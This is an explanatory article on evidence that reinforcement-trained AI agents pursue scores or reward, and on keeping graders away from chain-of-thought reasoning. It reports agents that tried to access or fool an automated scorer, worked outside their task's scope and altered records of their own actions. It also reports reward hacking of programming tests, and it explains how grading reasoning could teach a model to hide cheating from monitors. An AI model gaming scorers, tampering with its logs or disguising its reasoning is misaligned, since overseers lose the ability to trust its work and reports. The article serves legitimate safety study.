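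The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or gain access to the scorer. For about 30, it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail and considered the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

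As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the record. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. So they were trying to satisfy a scoring process they had inferred from a published paper.

This behaviour is relevant to the dispute over whether training makes reward a system's goal. A system that cared only about doing the task as intended would have had no reason to continue once it recognised that the task was impossible. These agents kept trying to obtain a pass, and often acknowledged in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task's scope. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, with little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

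The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a score even when doing so conflicts with their instructions, but weaker evidence that they pursue reward in the technical sense. A benchmark score doesn't ordinarily update the model, so passing would not have brought the kind of reward used in training. A habit of getting tasks marked as complete by any method that works could lead to the same behaviour, and Turner's account allows for this.

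Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which would be unexpected in a system that pursues only its own score. But several of them thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they were risking little. Another agent proposed an experiment of this kind, then cancelled its own version because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. The willingness to help others may also have come from training, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

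*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of whether a model seeks reward. Contrasting beliefs can separate seeking reward from trying to do the task, two aims that normally lead to the same action. If one version of a model expects a behaviour to earn reward and another expects it not to, a reward-seeking model should behave differently in the two cases, while one that aims only to do the task should not.

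### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI calls grading this reasoning directly during reinforcement learning one of the clearest risks to such monitoring, because it could teach a model to write misleading reasoning. METR lists OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought among the company's reassuring safety measures.

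The way policy gradients work gives developers a reason not to grade a model's reasoning. Suppose a model cheats on a programming test in two attempts and passes both times, but its reasoning mentions the cheating only in the first. A grader that sees only the program gives both attempts a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour either style of reasoning. If the grader also reads the reasoning and gives the first attempt 0, training favours the second attempt, in which the model cheats without mentioning it.

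Training still affects a model's reasoning when the grader can't see it. Under GRPO, for example, the tokens in the chain of thought share the attempt's advantage, so reasoning that leads to successful cheating becomes more likely. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes only the additional incentive to disguise it.

Monitoring a model's reasoning has helped OpenAI find faults in its rewards. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor was very successful at detecting when a model tried to get around programming tests. During training, that model discovered two forms of reward hacking that affected nearly all the training environments. OpenAI observed this cheating during training, which links it to reinforcement learning more directly than a test after release can.

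Developers have sometimes let graders see a model's chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened with some graders while OpenAI was training several recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic. One technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

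These practices are evidence of what developers expect training to reinforce, and the developers may have unpublished reasons for expecting it. They don't prove that grading a model's reasoning would make that reasoning misleading. OpenAI's own analysis suggests that limited, accidental grading need not have this effect, although it can't show what would happen if a developer deliberately penalised suspicious reasoning throughout training.

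### Tracing behaviour to its training

OpenAI describes GPT-4o's training as rating the model's responses and making highly rated ones more likely. This is consistent with a policy gradient, but the company did not name the algorithm or say whether it used a critic trained on TD errors. The explanation for the sycophancy doesn't depend on these details, because selecting the highest-rated of several answers, or using DPO on pairs of answers with different ratings, could also have favoured flattery.

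Even less is public about the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Nobody outside the company can therefore attribute the attack to temporal-difference learning or policy gradients themselves.

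The public reports on these deployed systems also include no control group, such as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained with only the reward or the algorithm changed. Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking did include comparisons of this kind. Among the deployed systems, the GPT-4o rollback comes closest to such a comparison, although the two versions differed in several ways.

The available cases are also a selective sample. Developers can report only the failures they notice, so a developer that monitors carefully may appear to have more problems than one that rarely checks. The Hugging Face transcripts came from agents that had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They describe those agents in detail but don't show how the others behaved.

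Outside evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for permission to publish. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI.
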